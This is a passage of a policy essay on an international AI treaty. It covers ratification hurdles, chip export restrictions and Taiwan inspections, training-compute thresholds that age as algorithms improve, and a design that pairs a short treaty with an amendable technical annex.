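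A treaty would fix some of these weaknesses, especially if it let inspectors into data centres. But the countries that matter most would have to ratify it. In the United States, ratification normally needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress has not yet passed any of the main bills on advanced AI, even though a bill needs a smaller majority. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which has flexible rules for private companies, had only one ratification after two years. A treaty with stricter duties would presumably be harder to get ratified.

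Supporters could reply that governments ratify quickly when they are frightened or their companies want them to. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. A large AI accident might change the politics within weeks. Waiting until then to start drafting would be unwise, which is one reason Scher and colleagues have already written the full text of an agreement that they don't expect anyone to sign soon.

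A treaty binds only the states that join, so a company could build its data centre in a country that hasn't joined. Belfield would prevent this by withholding advanced chips from countries without certified rules, and Scher and colleagues would deny them to all non-members. These bans could work while so few companies make the chips. They would also hurt universities and hospitals in countries that failed to qualify only because their parliaments were slow, so a treaty would need to offer a grace period and help with drafting laws.

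A chip agreement would have to cover Taiwan's factories, but Taiwan cannot join most treaties. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, which lets the agency inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip factories in the same way. An FATF-style standard would be easier to apply to Taiwan, which could adopt the rules as any other jurisdiction would, much as it already does with export controls.

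Inspection technology sets another limit. Ansari finds that the tools most useful for checking a treaty, such as meters built into chips, are also the least developed. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. By then China or others may make more of their own chips, without the meters. Until such tools exist, inspectors would have to visit in person and compare machines with records. They could do that in a few hundred large data centres, but hardly in every server room.

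### Thresholds that age

Most of these proposals need a threshold that separates large customers or models from the rest. For models, the threshold can be the total number of operations used in training, which is easier to measure than risk. More computing has also generally produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using such a threshold only as a first filter. Models above it would face further tests, and regulators would keep updating the threshold and add other measures.

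Governments and researchers have chosen very different thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's revoked order used 10²⁶, as does a 2025 California law on the most advanced models. Proposals for treaties are usually stricter. Scholefield and colleagues found limits from 10²¹, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. That is a 10,000-fold range, so one treaty could cover a company that another would leave out.

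A fixed threshold can catch too many models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A rule meant for a handful of companies would then apply to dozens. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

The same threshold can also miss dangerous models as developers learn to build capable models with less compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law that started at 10²⁶ would miss those models. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, so forecasts based on them may also overcount the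 models above a threshold.

The day after the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and another user replied that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, might still have used more than 10²⁶.

Training at this scale is still hard to hide. Even 10²⁵ operations would keep 4,000 H100s busy for a month at full speed, and at 2025 prices those chips would cost about $125 million. But this may change quickly as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, while Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three times.

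| Operations needed to match a model that takes 10²⁵ today | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

By the end of the third year, a group of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could train such a model in about five weeks at the faster rate or about nine months at the slower one. Neither figure is certain, because the trend may not continue and the new methods may not work as well on small groups of chips. This prospect is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computing, though restricting research would be much harder to reconcile with scientific freedom.

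Because the threshold ages in two ways, a government should raise it to avoid regulating hundreds of ordinary models but lower it to keep catching models that pose a given level of danger. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this could exempt frontier models.

Developers could instead measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have both published their companies' figures for it. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss a useful research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn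 much of what makes them useful and possibly dangerous. Cloud companies also can't see it, so it would not help with the duty to report customers.

An imperfect threshold does less harm with that reporting duty than with a ban. If the number is too low, a company fills in unnecessary forms, whereas a ban at the same level could stop harmless research. Governments could therefore set the reporting threshold well below the frontier and reserve closer checks for the largest customers. They would still have to change the threshold often. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler think it may need revision every couple of months. The treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil would require its parties to meet at least once a year. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to first change their lists of chemicals.

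### A short treaty with a technical standard

Governments could put the lasting duties in a treaty and leave the numbers to a technical body. The treaty might need only a few articles:

- Each party passes a law that makes cloud companies and chip sellers identify and report customers above the amounts in an annex.
- Each party gives a national authority the power to inspect companies and fine them.
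- Foreign experts evaluate each party and publish their findings.
- The parties restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that refuse to adopt equivalent laws.

The annex would contain the amounts, the method of counting operations, the acceptable proof of identity and the form of the report. The technical body could change any of these after, say, 90 days' notice. If national statutes referred to the annex "as amended", companies would have to follow the new version without another vote in parliament. British banks already have to follow changes to the FATF's black list this way.

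The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. If its parties fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them without a new ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI treaty could likewise let its parties change a number by vote but require ratification for a new duty.

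The draft by Scher and colleagues already contains part of this design. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This allows a fast response and protects both countries from rules they dislike, but it also lets either country end any emergency change after 30 days, perhaps because the change affected its own companies.

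Choosing the voting rule is probably the hardest part. If the technical body needed consensus, one government could block any change, as Russia has blocked new entries on the Wassenaar list. If a majority could decide, the US Senate might refuse to let foreigners set rules for American companies, and American courts might object to a statute whose content changes with a vote abroad. Governments could limit the body to changes within a fixed range, such as a factor of ten, or let each country opt out of a particular change. But an opt-out would bring back the uneven rules the treaty was supposed to remove, and large customers could rent computing power in the country with the highest threshold.

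A technical body would also need engineers who understand how companies train their newest models. Most of these engineers work for those companies and earn more there than an international organisation can pay. The body could borrow staff from national AI safety institutes, as the FATF borrows officials from its members. It would still depend on the companies for much of its information, and a company could argue for a threshold just high enough to exempt its own next model.

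The customer reports would be valuable to spies and competitors because they would show who was training a large model and when. Each national authority could keep the names and share only totals with the technical body, releasing details to another government if that government gave a specific reason for requesting them. Financial intelligence units exchange information in a similar way. Governments can abuse such requests, as Belarus did when it used legal-assistance agreements to get a human-rights activist's bank details from Poland and Lithuania. Each authority would therefore need the right to refuse requests and enough staff to examine them.

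The combined design does not remove the delay before ratification, but it could shorten the negotiations by leaving the most technical arguments for later. The main supplying countries could agree on the annex before the treaty, apply it through the export and emergency powers they already have, and seek new statutes to cover domestic customers. They would then have a working standard even if the treaty took ten years. But if the standard worked well enough, some of them might lose interest in ratifying the treaty.
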